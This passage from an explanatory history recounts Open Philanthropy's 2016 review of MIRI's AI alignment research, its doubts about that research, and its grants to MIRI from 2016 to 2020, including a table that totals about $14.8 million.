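In his 2016 essay reconsidering the silence of AI experts, Karnofsky also partly revised the principle behind his complaint about feedback loops. He had once been pessimistic about almost any project without repeated tests or competition to weed out bad ideas. After learning more about the history of philanthropy, he had more hope that careful reasoning could do a lot of good without such checks. He still thought they were very valuable and that many people who shared his concerns underrated them.

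So he was now more willing to fund work like MIRI's, though this didn't mean MIRI had passed the tests he proposed in 2011 and 2012.

That same year Open Philanthropy, with Karnofsky as executive director, carried out one of the most thorough outside reviews MIRI had ever had. MIRI chose five recent papers and results. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, including Amodei and Steinhardt, reviewed them, and it commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and why it might matter.

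The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one reviewer rated one paper much more highly. Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had asked for work by newer staff, so the comparison didn't cover everything MIRI had done. Its advisers also generally doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's main research agenda would be crucial for reducing the danger from AI. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI within 20 years by training large neural networks.

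MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the disappointing result is weak evidence against the research, but then it is hard to see what result would have counted against the research. Open Philanthropy had no better test, and noted that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

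### The grants

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years but settled on $500,000 because of its doubts about the research. It said one could have argued for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It decided to give something partly because its own assessment might be wrong, few people worked on the problem, and MIRI had described as early as 2001 how difficult it is to give an AI the right values. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the unusual amount of time they had spent on the review.

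Open Philanthropy did not retract the 2012 charges when it explained the grant, but its list of reservations no longer included the theft, poor financial controls or a gap between MIRI's goals and its daily work, even though the main investigator had discussed management and budgets with the staff. It repeated the complaints that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and that its undiplomatic communication had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the problem or reluctant to work on it. Sinick had worried about a similar effect in 2010.

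Open Philanthropy warned that it probably wouldn't keep supporting MIRI for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. Its support nevertheless grew:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | General support |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support over three years |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Stipends and guidance for programmers and others moving into AI safety |
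| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support over two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support |

These grants total about $14.8 million. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) says the funder had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach the year before and had found the quality of the research hard to judge. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2018) describes the 2018 grant, which was for people considering a career change and so depended much less on MIRI's own theories.

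A committee then took over the main decisions. It was responsible for the grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) and set the amount of the largest one in 2020. Open Philanthropy said in 2020 that its view of the basic advantages and disadvantages of supporting MIRI was largely unchanged. The grants are therefore good evidence that experienced donors now considered MIRI worth a substantial bet, but they don't show that anyone had answered the doubts about its research.

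MIRI has since dropped its plan to build Friendly AI itself, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012. It now argues for an international halt to AI development.
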